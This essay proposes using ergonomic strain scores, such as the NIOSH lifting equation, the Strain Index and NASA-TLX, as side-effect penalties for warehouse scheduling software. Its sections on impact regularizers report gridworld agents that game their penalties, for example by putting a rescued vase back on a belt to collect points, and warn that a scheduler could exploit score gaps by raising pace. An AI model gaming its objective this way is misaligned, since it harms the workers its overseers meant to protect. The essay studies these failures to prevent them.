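# Measuring the Strain That Optimizing Systems Put on the People Who Work Beside Them

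## Side effects on people and the penalties proposed against them

In many workplaces, software now decides which shelf a robot carries to which worker, which courier gets which order, and which scan a radiologist reads first. Engineers tune this software to optimize something they can measure, most often throughput, the number of work units per hour. Throughput can rise because machines waste less time or because people reach, lift, decide and check faster, and the gain counts the same either way.

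AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, uses the term *negative side effect* for harm that a system causes because its objective leaves out the thing harmed. The field also has a family of mathematical penalties against such effects. Ergonomics, the study of how work suits the human body and mind, has spent decades measuring strain. The connection between the two fields is *load transfer*, the physical work, mental work or time pressure that a system's operation moves onto people. Penalising load transfer requires a numerical measure of it, and ergonomic measures of strain could provide one.

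### One picking station

Consider a picking station in a warehouse. A worker stands in one place. Robots drive up one after another, each carrying a tall shelf, and a screen shows which item to take and which box to put it in. A scheduler decides which robot comes when. A very simple scheduler, invented for illustration, could maximise

R = (items picked) − k · (metres driven by robots)

with k as the cost of a metre of driving.

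Each item adds one to R, whether it is at waist height, at ankle height or reachable only from a step stool. If the shelf with the ankle-height item is a few metres closer, the scheduler sends that one. Tighter scheduling might also raise the station's rate from 300 items an hour to 400, cutting the time per item from 12 seconds to nine. The three seconds removed count as idle time in R, but they may have been rest for the worker's shoulders. R also leaves out a benefit to the worker, since robots that bring the shelves save a lot of walking.

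*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) traces negative side effects to objectives that cover one task and ignore the rest of a large environment. A designer who writes such an objective "implicitly expresses indifference over environmental variables that might actually be harmful to change". In the paper's example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. When the objective doesn't penalize disruption, even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption.

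The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the system could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising "change to the environment" in general, with a term they called an *impact regularizer*. They expected this to help because the world already reflects, to some extent, what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good.

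### Baseline, deviation and weight

The penalised reward usually looks like this:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world (robots, shelves, the worker's posture and tiredness), a is the system's action, such as sending a shelf, and R is the reward that the designer wrote. The baseline b is the state against which the system's effect is measured, d measures how far s has moved from b, and the weight λ, zero or more, sets how much reward the system loses per unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reports that most proposals take this form and explains why a penalty is used. Designers can usually describe the task well, since the task is why they are building the system, but they could never finish listing everything that should stay as it is. The term λ · d is a rough substitute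 for that list.

The baseline is easy to get wrong. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves between squares. They scored behaviour from 0 to 1, where 0 was the bad behaviour each gridworld encourages and 1 was what a sensible designer would want.

Penalizing an agent for departures from the starting state, the obvious baseline, can lead it to interfere with people. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty can give the agent a reason to take the dish away. With two of the three deviation measures, the agent did so and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

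The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the system had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when a vase is riding a belt towards its destruction and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt.

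The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes this incentive. It is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action, so the system is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the system puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks some steps later, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this with rollouts, which simulate both worlds forward with the system idle in each and compare the futures.

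For d, the crudest candidate is *unreachability*, how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. Once that has become impossible the measure sits at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* is sensitive to the amount of damage:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where reach(b, x) is near 1 if the agent could get from b to x quickly and 0 if it never could. *Attainable utility*, the measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals:

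d(s, b) = average over a set of goals g of |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|

V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from s if g were its goal. The idea is that an action that changes the agent's prospects on many goals has probably changed the world a lot. In a gridworld where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner permanently, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

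Someone then has to choose λ. If it is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the system stops working. λ also has to convert between units, since R may be measured in items and d in something else. A common procedure is to start with a high λ and lower it until the system behaves as desired, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the system can go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in gridworlds and kept whichever did best on a hidden score of the designer's true preferences. A warehouse has no such score, and the closest substitute is the injury log, which can lag by months.

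### A price or a limit

A penalty works as a price: the system may cause any amount of deviation as long as the reward covers it. A *hard limit* is a bound that the system may not cross whatever it would gain:

maximise R subject to H ≤ c

where H is the harm and c the most that the designer allows.

λ can serve as a Lagrange multiplier, so a suitable λ gives the penalised problem the same solution as the limited one. This match holds only while other conditions stay the same. If each item becomes worth twice as much, for example in the weeks before Christmas, a scheduler with a fixed λ will tend to accept more strain, because the same strain now produces more value. A scheduler with a fixed c stays within c and forgoes the extra items. Holding harm steady with a penalty therefore requires adjusting λ as conditions change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes roughly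 this approach. It builds on attainable utility, recalibrates the weight during operation, and derives formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to limits because a strict limit can forbid actions that people want. For example, a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette. They grant that limits work well when the designer knows exactly what the system must avoid. A warehouse operator is closer to that position than the designer of a general household robot, so the objection is weaker for picking stations, but the operator still needs a defensible value for c.

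Penalizing side effects can reduce cooperation as well as harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments on language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The agents did favours for one another, and some of those favours were traps that could harm an absent team. A side-effect penalty cut the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

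*RLVP* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Penalising destructive actions that a program could verify made them six times rarer than training on outcomes alone did, and the agent issued more productive commands overall. The paper's design rules call for penalising a concrete action and giving a matching reward for the compliant alternative. At the picking station, that would mean penalising the system for sending a shelf that forces an ankle-height pick and rewarding it for sending one that allows a waist-height pick.

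### Why penalties on change fit workers poorly

Side-effect penalties protect workers less easily than vases because workers change what they do on their own. They speed up, slow down, swap hands and go for coffee, and a penalty measured from the starting state penalizes the system for all of it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that such a system would resist the actions of every other agent around it. Inaction is no better as a baseline here. If the scheduler does nothing, no shelves arrive and nobody picks anything, so every pick counts as impact. The paper also suggests comparing with a policy already known to be safe, and for a worker a natural candidate is the same job at a pace the worker sets. Workers' adaptations can also hide strain. A worker who is falling behind may keep the pick rate steady by overreaching instead of fetching the step stool.

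Attainable utility in its original form penalizes gains as well as losses, so a similar penalty would count against the robots even for beneficial changes, such as sparing people the walking. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may pick the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off harmless oxygen. Measuring strain by counting a worker's movements would repeat the mistake, since a hundred easy reaches may do less damage than ten bad lifts.

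Fatigue builds up and partly recovers. *Mentally Demanding Work and Strain* reviews experiments in which it grows over minutes of demanding work, and field studies that find more of it in people who work over eight hours a day. Rollouts account for this poorly. To calculate the penalty for one more shelf, the stepwise method simulates a future in which the system goes idle straight afterwards and the worker rests, but the real scheduler sends another shelf nine seconds later. If damage begins only once fatigue passes some threshold, each shelf can look nearly harmless even though the whole shift is harmful. Simulating with the system's current policy, as Lindner and colleagues recommend, would fix this particular problem.

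It would not solve the problem of delay, because injuries to tendons and joints can take months to appear. A rollout long enough to capture them would need a model of how human tissue wears and heals, and of what else each worker did in the meantime.

### Penalising losses to other people

Amodei and colleagues themselves regarded side effects as a proxy. What matters in the end is negative externalities, costs that fall on others, and a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up that remark. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the system itself can still do. Alamdari and colleagues put the prospects of others into the reward. In one version, the system receives this on reaching a final state s′:

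r = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

r₁ is the system's own reward and s₀ the starting state. Each V is a value function, a rule that gives the reward another agent can expect from a given state onwards. P(V) is the probability of that V, and the sum runs over all the candidates. γ discounts the future, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh the system's own reward against the prospects of the others. Because of the min, the reward falls if others end up worse off than at the start and does not rise if they end up better off. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) is just V(s₀) minus any loss, the formula is the familiar R − λ · d again, apart from a constant: d is the expected loss to others, and γ · α₂ plays the part of λ.

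Other versions drop the min, so that the system gains from helping, or use only the worst case. These versions led to different best policies in a gridworld where an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the others. When the agent got credit for the others' average prospects, the best policy was to leave the doll closer to most of them. With the worst-case version, it was to shorten the trip for whoever was farthest away. With the min, it was to leave the doll where it lay, because moving it would have hurt one of the others. The same choice arises when a scheduler can spare nine pickers by sending every heavy shelf to the tenth.

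The numerical results come from a crafting game in which two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. The learning agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the reward of the other agent, which follows a fixed routine.

| Weight α₂ on the other agent | Learning agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
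| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the learning agent leaves with the key and the other agent never finishes. Returning the key loses the learning agent 1 point and saves the other 90, so the learning agent starts returning it at a weight of 1/90, about 0.011. Above a weight of 1, it waits and lets the other go first. A very small weight on the other agent's outcome therefore captured the whole joint gain, which is encouraging if workplaces also contain easy fixes that nobody has put into the objective.

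The method assumes a lot about the others. The designer must supply a probability distribution over their value functions or reward functions, and Alamdari and colleagues did not attempt to show how to get a realistic one. The others must also follow fixed policies, without learning, and have rewards on comparable scales. In the basic version they act only after the system has finished, which fits a household robot working in an empty house better than people working a shift alongside the system. The same group's follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), presents the approach as a way to respect the differing values of many people, but somebody would still have to specify a picker's value function before a scheduler could use it.

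### An ergonomic score in place of d

Ergonomists already turn joint angles, force and repetition into posture risk scores, and answers to questionnaires into ratings of mental workload. Such a score, E, could stand where d stood:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · E(s, a)

The score E could equally serve as a limit, E ≤ c, and some roboticists have built planners with a strain term. Using such a score reduces several of the problems described above. A higher score means more risk, so a change that makes the work easier lowers the penalty. The score can have a fixed reference level, so the designer does not need to imagine what would happen if the system did nothing. A posture score is also much easier to verify than a worker's expected welfare, because it applies to a particular pick.

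The penalty's weakness is that E measures exposure, or what the job demands, while the harm is an injury or burnout that comes later. A scheduler optimising against the score will exploit whatever the score leaves out. If E covers posture but not pace, the scheduler can assign picks at the ideal waist height but at an exhausting rate. An ergonomic penalty is therefore only as good as the score's ability to predict harm, and it has to cover the kinds of load that workers actually bear.

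### Pace, leftover work and supervision

An optimizing system can shift load onto the people who work beside it in at least three ways. It can set the pace of their work, take the easy tasks and leave them the hard ones, or leave them supervising it.

Machine pacing has the longest research record. *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (Hurrell and Colligan, 1987) describes paced work as work at a rate other than the one a person would choose, and sorts jobs by who starts each task and who controls how long it takes. In fully paced work, the machine does both. The poultry inspectors in *Stress/strain and linespeed in paced work* (1981), for instance, usually faced 15 to 23 carcasses a minute. At the picking station, the robot starts the task and the worker controls how long it takes, unless a target or a queue of robots puts pressure on them to hurry. Hurrell and Colligan noted that researchers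 had hardly studied this mix of machine and worker control.

The cleanest evidence on pace comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Control over work pace, job strain and cardiovascular responses in middle-aged men* (Steptoe, Fieldman and colleagues, 1993). The experiment randomly assigned 40 men aged 55 to 65 to do two tasks either at their own pace or at an imposed one, with the demands of the two conditions matched. On a visual puzzle, blood pressure rose by an average of 19.8/9.4 mmHg in the self-paced men and 34.1/15.5 in the others. On a mirror-drawing task, the rises were 28.2/13.7 and 41.8/19.5. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in both groups but did not differ between them. Because the tasks were short and the men were older, the results are limited evidence about disease after years on a production line. They show that the same work can raise blood pressure more when someone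 else sets the pace, an effect that neither a posture score nor a count of finished units would measure.

Field studies mostly point the same way but are much harder to interpret. Caplan, Cobb and colleagues (1975), in *Job Demands and Worker Health*, surveyed 2,010 men in 23 jobs and found the highest overall stress and strain among assemblers and relief workers on machine-paced lines. Assembly line workers also had simple tasks, little use for their skills and little say in decisions, so pace is only one possible cause. Hurrell and Colligan describe an interview study by Broadbent and Gath in a British car plant that tried to separate the causes. It found that repetition was associated with dissatisfaction and pacing with anxiety. A Swedish comparison of 14 paced workers with 10 in freer jobs found more noradrenaline, a hormone of arousal, in the paced group. But a stapling experiment found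 no rise in heart rate or blood pressure, and few of the field studies controlled for age, pay or shift. Hurrell and Colligan concluded that the effects of pacing are not always negative but are seldom positive, which seems about right.

More automation can come with less strain. In *The influence of production systems on physiological responses*, 16 women rotated between three systems for sorting wooden slats, and their adrenaline and noradrenaline were 14 per cent lower on the most automated one. Designers can also change the pace of work. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* found that a slower robot partner lowered reported mental demand and time pressure, although giving the human more autonomy had a broader effect. The slower robot also lengthened the work cycle, which a throughput objective would count as a loss.

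Bainbridge made the argument about leftover work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and designers may give little thought to supporting that work. The easy parts of the job disappear, and the difficult parts become harder because skills fade without practice. An operator who has spent months watching a machine has to take over just when something has gone wrong, and needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual to do it. The effect could be even clearer in other jobs. If software clears the routine cases, a person may find the work harder even while handling fewer cases per hour.

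Supervising a machine is also work, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Companies also install the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with examples from other people's studies, but one of them, a 1980 experiment by Ephrath, directly concerns workload. Operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument three decades later and found that faster, more reliable technology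 had not removed the problem, and that there were new ironies as well as the old ones.

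## How strain and workload are measured, and how well the scores predict harm

Counting injuries is the most direct way to find out whether a scheduler harms people. An injury count is an *outcome measure*, a record of the harm itself, and every other measure must ultimately agree with it. But the count comes too late for someone who retunes a scheduler every week, and it leaves most cases out. *Reliability Analysis of Observation-Based Exposure Assessment Tools for the Upper Extremities* (Graben, Schall and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that only 6 to 8% of musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs) of the arm and hand are ever recorded. MSDs are injuries to muscles, tendons, joints, nerves or discs, and they often build up over years of repeated strain. *Occupational biomechanical risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome surgery* (Stjernbrandt, Liv and colleagues, 2025) studied 203,866 Swedish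 construction workers who had joined a health programme between 1971 and 1993, and counted operations for carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, between 2001 and 2019.

Small numbers of cases also make a change in risk hard to detect. *Modeling the Effect of the 2018 Revised ACGIH Hand Activity Threshold Limit*, by Yung, Dale and colleagues, analysed a group of American workers with hand-intensive jobs, of whom about three in every 100 developed carpal tunnel syndrome each year. At that rate, a warehouse with 100 such workers would expect three new cases a year. If a new scheduler raised the risk by half, the warehouse would expect four or five. But even at the old risk, chance alone would produce four or more cases about one year in three.

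An *exposure measure*, such as a posture score, gives a result the same day, but somebody first has to show that it forecasts harm.

### Lifting

The best-known score for lifting comes from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety and health. Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, start from 23 kg, the limit under ideal conditions, and multiply it by six factors, none larger than 1:

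RWL = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

LI = weight of the load ÷ RWL

The recommended weight limit (RWL) is the load that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to eight hours without a higher risk of back pain from lifting. LI stands for lifting index.

| Multiplier | What it depends on | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HM | H, horizontal distance from ankles to hands (cm) | 25 ÷ H |
| VM | height of the hands above the floor (cm) | 1 − 0.003 × (distance from 75 cm) |
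| DM | D, vertical distance the load travels (cm) | 0.82 + 4.5 ÷ D |
| AM | A, angle of the load to the side of the body (degrees) | 1 − 0.0032 × A |
| FM | lifts per minute, length of the work, height of the hands | from a table, 1.00 down to 0 |
| CM | quality of the grip | 1.00, 0.95 or 0.90 |

If a worker lifts a 10 kg box with good handles a short way up from 75 cm off the floor, keeping it close to the body and not twisting, every multiplier except frequency is 1. For work lasting more than two hours, the manual gives a frequency multiplier of 0.65 at 2 lifts a minute and 0.45 at 4. Going from 2 lifts a minute to 4 therefore lowers the weight limit from 14.95 kg to 10.35 kg and raises the lifting index from 0.67 to 0.97, with the same box and posture. The index would be 1.24 at the picking station's 300 items an hour, or 5 a minute, and about 1.84 at 400 items an hour.

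NIOSH recommends designing every lifting job to an index of 1 or less. Some experts think that selected, stronger workers can go above 1 safely, but they agree that nearly everyone is at higher risk above 3. Waters and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew how risk changed with the index between 1 and 3, and that the index cannot predict the size of the risk for a given individual or the exact share of workers at higher risk.

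The equation groups work into three durations: up to one hour, up to two, and up to eight. The index therefore jumps at the cutoffs, though the strain on a person's back does not. At 4 lifts a minute, the multiplier drops from 0.72 to 0.45 once the work passes two hours, so the index for the box rises from 0.60 to 0.97 between one minute and the next.

The exclusions matter more for warehouses. The equation doesn't apply to lifting with one hand, in a cramped space, while kneeling, or faster than about 76 cm a second, and it assumes that the worker does little carrying, pushing or walking. Much of what a picker handles is small enough for one hand, so the lifting index has no valid value for most picks. The index suits cases and crates much better. A faster pace lowers FM and can also lower AM, which falls when workers lift from the side. The manual lists productivity standards that cut the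 time per lift among the reasons they do so.

### Repeated work with the hands

For light, fast work, ergonomists need a score built around the hand. Garg, Moore and Kapellusch (2017), in *The Revised Strain Index*, multiply five factors together:

RSI = force × frequency × duration × posture × hours

The force factor depends on I, the share of a worker's maximum strength that one exertion takes. An observer usually estimates I by rating the effort from 0 to 10 on the Borg scale and dividing by 10. For values of I up to 0.4, the factor is 30·I³ − 15.6·I² + 13·I + 0.4. The frequency factor is 0.10 + 0.25·E, where E is the number of exertions per minute, up to 90. The duration factor is 0.45 + 0.31·D, where D is the length of each exertion in seconds, up to 60. A straight wrist has a posture factor of 1, and an eight-hour day has an hours factor of almost exactly 1. Garg and colleagues call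 a score up to 10 "safe" and anything higher "hazardous", but add that precise limits will depend on later studies and on how much risk governments and employers accept.

The index responds to pace. Suppose that a worker picks for eight hours, and that each pick takes three one-second exertions at a fifth of the worker's strength, with a straight wrist. At 300 picks an hour, the worker makes 15 exertions a minute and the score is 7.7. At 400 picks an hour, the score is 10.1, just over the limit.

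If workers reach the higher rate by snatching at things, so that each exertion lasts 0.75 seconds, the score falls back to 9.1 and the hurried job counts as safe. Garg and colleagues removed a variable for speed of work that the original 1995 index included. In their experience speed had rarely mattered, and frequency and duration partly cover it. They concede that the index may miss very rapid movements of the arm or hand. This simplification seems reasonable for ordinary factory jobs, but it's more worrying in a score meant to restrain software that speeds people up.

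Another reason the older version was worse at scoring pace is that its frequency factor stopped rising at 20 exertions a minute, a rate that 60% of the jobs in one study exceeded. It also sorted inputs into categories, so an increase from 29% to 30% of maximum strength could double a task's score from 4.5 to 9. When Garg and colleagues simulated 13,944 tasks, those with an old score of 4.5 had revised scores from 2.0 to 37.6. The revised score changes smoothly with its inputs, but its multipliers are still based on professional judgement because nobody had enough injury data to derive them.

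A simpler limit comes from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which publishes voluntary exposure limits. It needs only two ratings, both from 0 to 10: the peak force of the hand, and the hand activity level (HAL), which combines how often the hand exerts force with how little it rests. Under the 2018 version,

maximum peak force = 0.56 × (10 − HAL)

At a HAL of 4, the job may demand a peak force of up to about 3.4, and at a HAL of 6, only about 2.2. A lower *action limit*, two points of force below the main one, marks where employers should start watching workers' health more closely. The rule already takes the form of a hard limit, and it allows less force as the pace rises. However, ACGIH designed it for people who repeat a single task, and an observer has to judge the HAL.

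### Posture scores

An observer using RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) usually picks a typical or especially demanding moment in a task. The observer scores the angles of the arm and wrist, then the neck, trunk and legs, adds points for muscle use and force, and reads a final score between 1 and 7 from a table. According to OHCOW's *RULA worksheets* (2022), from a group of occupational health clinics in Ontario, a score of 1 or 2 is acceptable unless the worker holds or repeats the posture for long periods. A score of 3 or 4 means the task needs further investigation, 5 or 6 means it needs changes soon, and 7 means it needs changes immediately.

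RULA gives little weight to repetition. The Ergonomics Center's *RULA Scoring Sheet* (2020) adds one muscle-use point when a worker repeats an action more than four times a minute or holds a posture for over a minute. A picker handling 300 items an hour already has that point, and would get no more at 400 or 1,000. Repetition also affects the force score, but only as a category. The muscle-use point may not even change the final score. In the Ergonomics Center's *RULA Quick Reference Tables* (2020), a worker whose neck, trunk and legs score 3 gets a final score of 3 whether the arm scores 3 or 4. The scale also stops at 7, so a posture that already scores 7 can get worse without changing the score.

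REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment) covers the whole body and includes grip and sudden changes of posture, but it treats repetition just as crudely, adding one point if the worker repeats small movements more than four times a minute. *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review* (Kee, 2022) reports that neither method accounts for recovery or for how long the work lasts. If either one is used alone, an optimizing system could get a good score by assigning waist-height picks at an exhausting rate.

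### Damage that adds up

Engineers have a standard way of predicting when a metal part will crack under repeated loading, and ergonomists have borrowed it. The Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool (LiFFT) uses the weight of each kind of load, its distance from the lower back, and the number of times the worker lifts it in a day. The underlying rule is a sum:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of lifts of the first kind, and N₁ is the number that would wear the tissue to failure if the worker did only those lifts. N falls steeply as the load on the back rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the tissue could survive 1,000 lifts of a heavy crate or 100,000 of a light box. Lifting ten crates would then do as much damage as lifting 1,000 boxes, since either would use up 1% of the tissue's life.

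This form is attractive for a scheduler. Every lift adds to D, so D increases with pace, and software could calculate how much each shelf would add before sending it. The sum also doesn't jump at two hours. But it is the same whatever the order of the lifts and however long the breaks between them, so it doesn't account for the fact that tendons, unlike steel, heal to some extent overnight.

### Mental workload

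Observers can't see attention the way they can see posture, so the most common way to measure mental workload is to ask the person doing the task. The NASA-TLX, a questionnaire developed at NASA, has six scales, each from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high performance score means the person thinks the task went badly. In the full version, the person also compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs and chooses which of each pair contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average.

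Whether these ratings should be added up at all is disputed. A plain average treats 10 points of frustration as equal to 10 points of time pressure, and a step from 20 to 30 as equal to a step from 80 to 90. Nothing in the questionnaire establishes that either is true. If new software takes over some of the thinking in a job but makes people hurry, for example, the average could hide the added time pressure.

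| Scale | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 60 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 20 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 90 |
| Performance | 20 | 20 |
| Effort | 50 | 50 |
| Frustration | 50 | 30 |
| **Plain average** | **40** | **40** |

The plain average is the same before and after, although time pressure has more than doubled. Whether the software appears to have helped depends on how the worker ranks the sources of workload. For someone who ranks time pressure first, then effort, mental demand, frustration, performance and physical demand, the weighted score rises from 46.7 to 54.7. For someone who ranks mental demand first, then effort, frustration, performance, time pressure and physical demand, it falls from 48.7 to 38.

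A single total for the six NASA-TLX scales is convenient, and it usually rises when experimenters make a task harder. That justifies using the total to compare two versions of a cockpit display, but only weakly supports using it as a penalty, because software could then raise time pressure and offset it by lowering mental demand. Reporting the six scales separately avoids most of this problem. An operator would also have to invent a limit, because there is no accepted threshold at which a NASA-TLX score becomes harmful.

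Bodily signals can be measured without interrupting people to ask questions. Mental effort widens the pupils and tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more even, which lowers *heart-rate variability*. But physical exertion and breathing also affect heart-rate variability, and light affects the pupils. These signals would therefore be a poor measure of mental effort in somebody who walks, lifts and turns between a bright screen and a dark shelf. They are easier to interpret in a seated job with steady lighting.

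A *secondary task* tests how much attention the main job leaves over. For example, a person presses a button whenever a tone sounds while doing the main job, and slower or missed responses suggest that the job takes more attention. This test matches the definition of mental workload more closely than heartbeat measures do. However, responding to the tone adds work, which is fine in a simulator but hard to justify while a radiologist is reading real scans.

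### What happened to the workers who were scored

The best evidence on hand scores comes from six research teams, funded by NIOSH, that followed American workers between 2001 and 2010 and later pooled their data. In *Exposure–response relationships for the ACGIH threshold limit value for hand-activity level*, Kapellusch, Gerr and colleagues (2014) analysed 2,751 workers who did not have carpal tunnel syndrome at the start. Analysts rated the force and repetition in each job without knowing the workers' health, and other staff asked about symptoms and tested nerves without knowing the job ratings. Workers counted as cases if they had both symptoms and an abnormal nerve test, and 186 became cases within about six years. This is a good design because the jobs were rated before the disease appeared, so the disease could not influence the ratings.

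Each extra point of peak force raised the rate of new cases by 14% (95% confidence interval 5 to 25%). Each extra point of repetition raised it by 4%, but the interval of −7 to 15% is compatible with no effect. *Biomechanical risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome* (2015) found a similar pattern among 2,474 workers from five of these research groups. Frequent forceful exertions were associated with 1.84 times the rate of new cases, while total repetition rate and wrist posture were not associated with the rate.

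Pace may do harm even when the work is light. Kapellusch and colleagues also describe an Italian cohort of more than 4,000 workers in which repetition was the stronger of the two factors, and they couldn't resolve the difference between the findings. Those findings cover only carpal tunnel syndrome. For elbow disorders, *Quantitative Measures of Physical Risk Factors Associated with Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* lists one result in which the odds were 2.2 times as high among people who made at least four repetitive elbow or wrist movements a minute for at least 2.5 hours a day. In another, the odds were 10.6 times as high, with an interval from 4 to 28, among men who worked at about three movements a second for over an hour a day. The exact size of the effect is very uncertain, but I wouldn't drop pace from a score because of the wrist data alone.

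The pooled data also exposed a flaw in the ACGIH limit as it stood in 2001. Workers between the old action limit and the old main limit had 1.7 times the rate of new cases of those below both, and workers above the main limit had 1.5 times. The action limit was where the risk began. In 2018 ACGIH moved the main limit down to the line where the action limit had been. Yung and colleagues then applied the new limits to the same 2,751 workers:

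| Exposure under the 2018 limits | Workers | New cases | Cases per 100 worker-years | Relative rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the action limit | 649 | 34 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| Between the two limits | 936 | 52 | 2.30 | 1.16 (0.73–1.85) |
| Above the main limit | 1,166 | 100 | 4.16 | 1.99 (1.28–3.10) |

The revised main limit falls where the rate of cases roughly doubles. Yung and colleagues estimate that keeping everyone below it might have prevented a quarter of all cases. The same data had helped prompt the revision, so this is a weaker test of the limit than a new cohort would be.

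The table also shows that a score can predict risk well for a group but poorly for one person. Of the 186 workers who developed the syndrome, 86 had worked below the limit. Some 54% of the workers who developed it had worked above the limit, as had 42% of those who didn't. About 96 in 100 workers above the limit did not develop the syndrome in a given year.

*Validation of the Revised Strain Index for Predicting Risk* (Kapellusch, Bao and colleagues, 2021) tested the index on 1,372 workers from three of the research sites, 157 of whom developed carpal tunnel syndrome. Workers above the limit of 10 had 1.45 times the rate of new cases (interval 1.11 to 1.91). Compared with workers at 8.5 or below, those above 15 had 1.79 times the rate. Each extra point on the index was associated with a 1.9 to 3.3% higher rate, depending on the model. If that relation is causal, the move from 300 to 400 picks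 an hour in the earlier example would raise the rate by about 5 to 8%. The rate rises gradually, with no jump at 10, so setting the limit there is a choice about how much risk to accept.

None of these hand scores includes how much control people have over their work. *Personal and workplace psychosocial risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome*, another analysis of the six teams' data, found 1.86 times the rate of new cases among workers under high job strain, which usually means high demands with little control. Social support at work was associated with roughly half the rate. These effects are about as large as that of exceeding the ACGIH limit. A scheduler that takes control of the pace away from workers could therefore raise their risk even if force and repetition stay the same.

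In 1994, Waters and colleagues wrote that the NIOSH lifting equation had not been fully validated. The foreword to the 2021 edition refers to later studies that validated the equation's lifting index as a measure of risk, and calls the index a valid and practical tool for most two-handed lifting. However, NIOSH is assessing its own equation, and it gives no figures for how much the risk of back pain rises with each point on the index. The evidence is enough to compare two designs of a lifting job, but setting a penalty weight would require that figure.

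RULA and REBA have much less evidence behind them. Kee counts ten studies of the predictive validity of RULA, REBA or OWAS, a related method. Nine relied on symptom questionnaires, mostly comparing scores with aches that people already had, which is not really prediction. The tenth, one of Kee's own, used cases that doctors had diagnosed. RULA's action levels matched the outcomes in 44.8% of comparisons and REBA's in 22.1%. Neither figure would justify letting a machine trade throughput against the score.

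### Whether two people get the same score

A score that depends on who does the scoring can't predict much. Kee reports that 50 new raters scoring the same work agreed 58% of the time with RULA (kappa 0.20) and 50% of the time with REBA (kappa 0.26), where a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But their scores correlated at about 0.8 with an expert's, so beginners can rank postures from better to worse even when they disagree about the category. Other studies of RULA, with far fewer raters, found moderate to good agreement.

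Even the same rater may give a different score the second time. *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation to Brazilian-Portuguese and reliability analysis* reported that a rater who used REBA twice chose the same action level only 15% of the time. REBA and RULA also disagree. RULA gave the higher risk in 30 of the 36 studies that Kee found comparing them, so an operator could make a warehouse look safer by switching from RULA to REBA.

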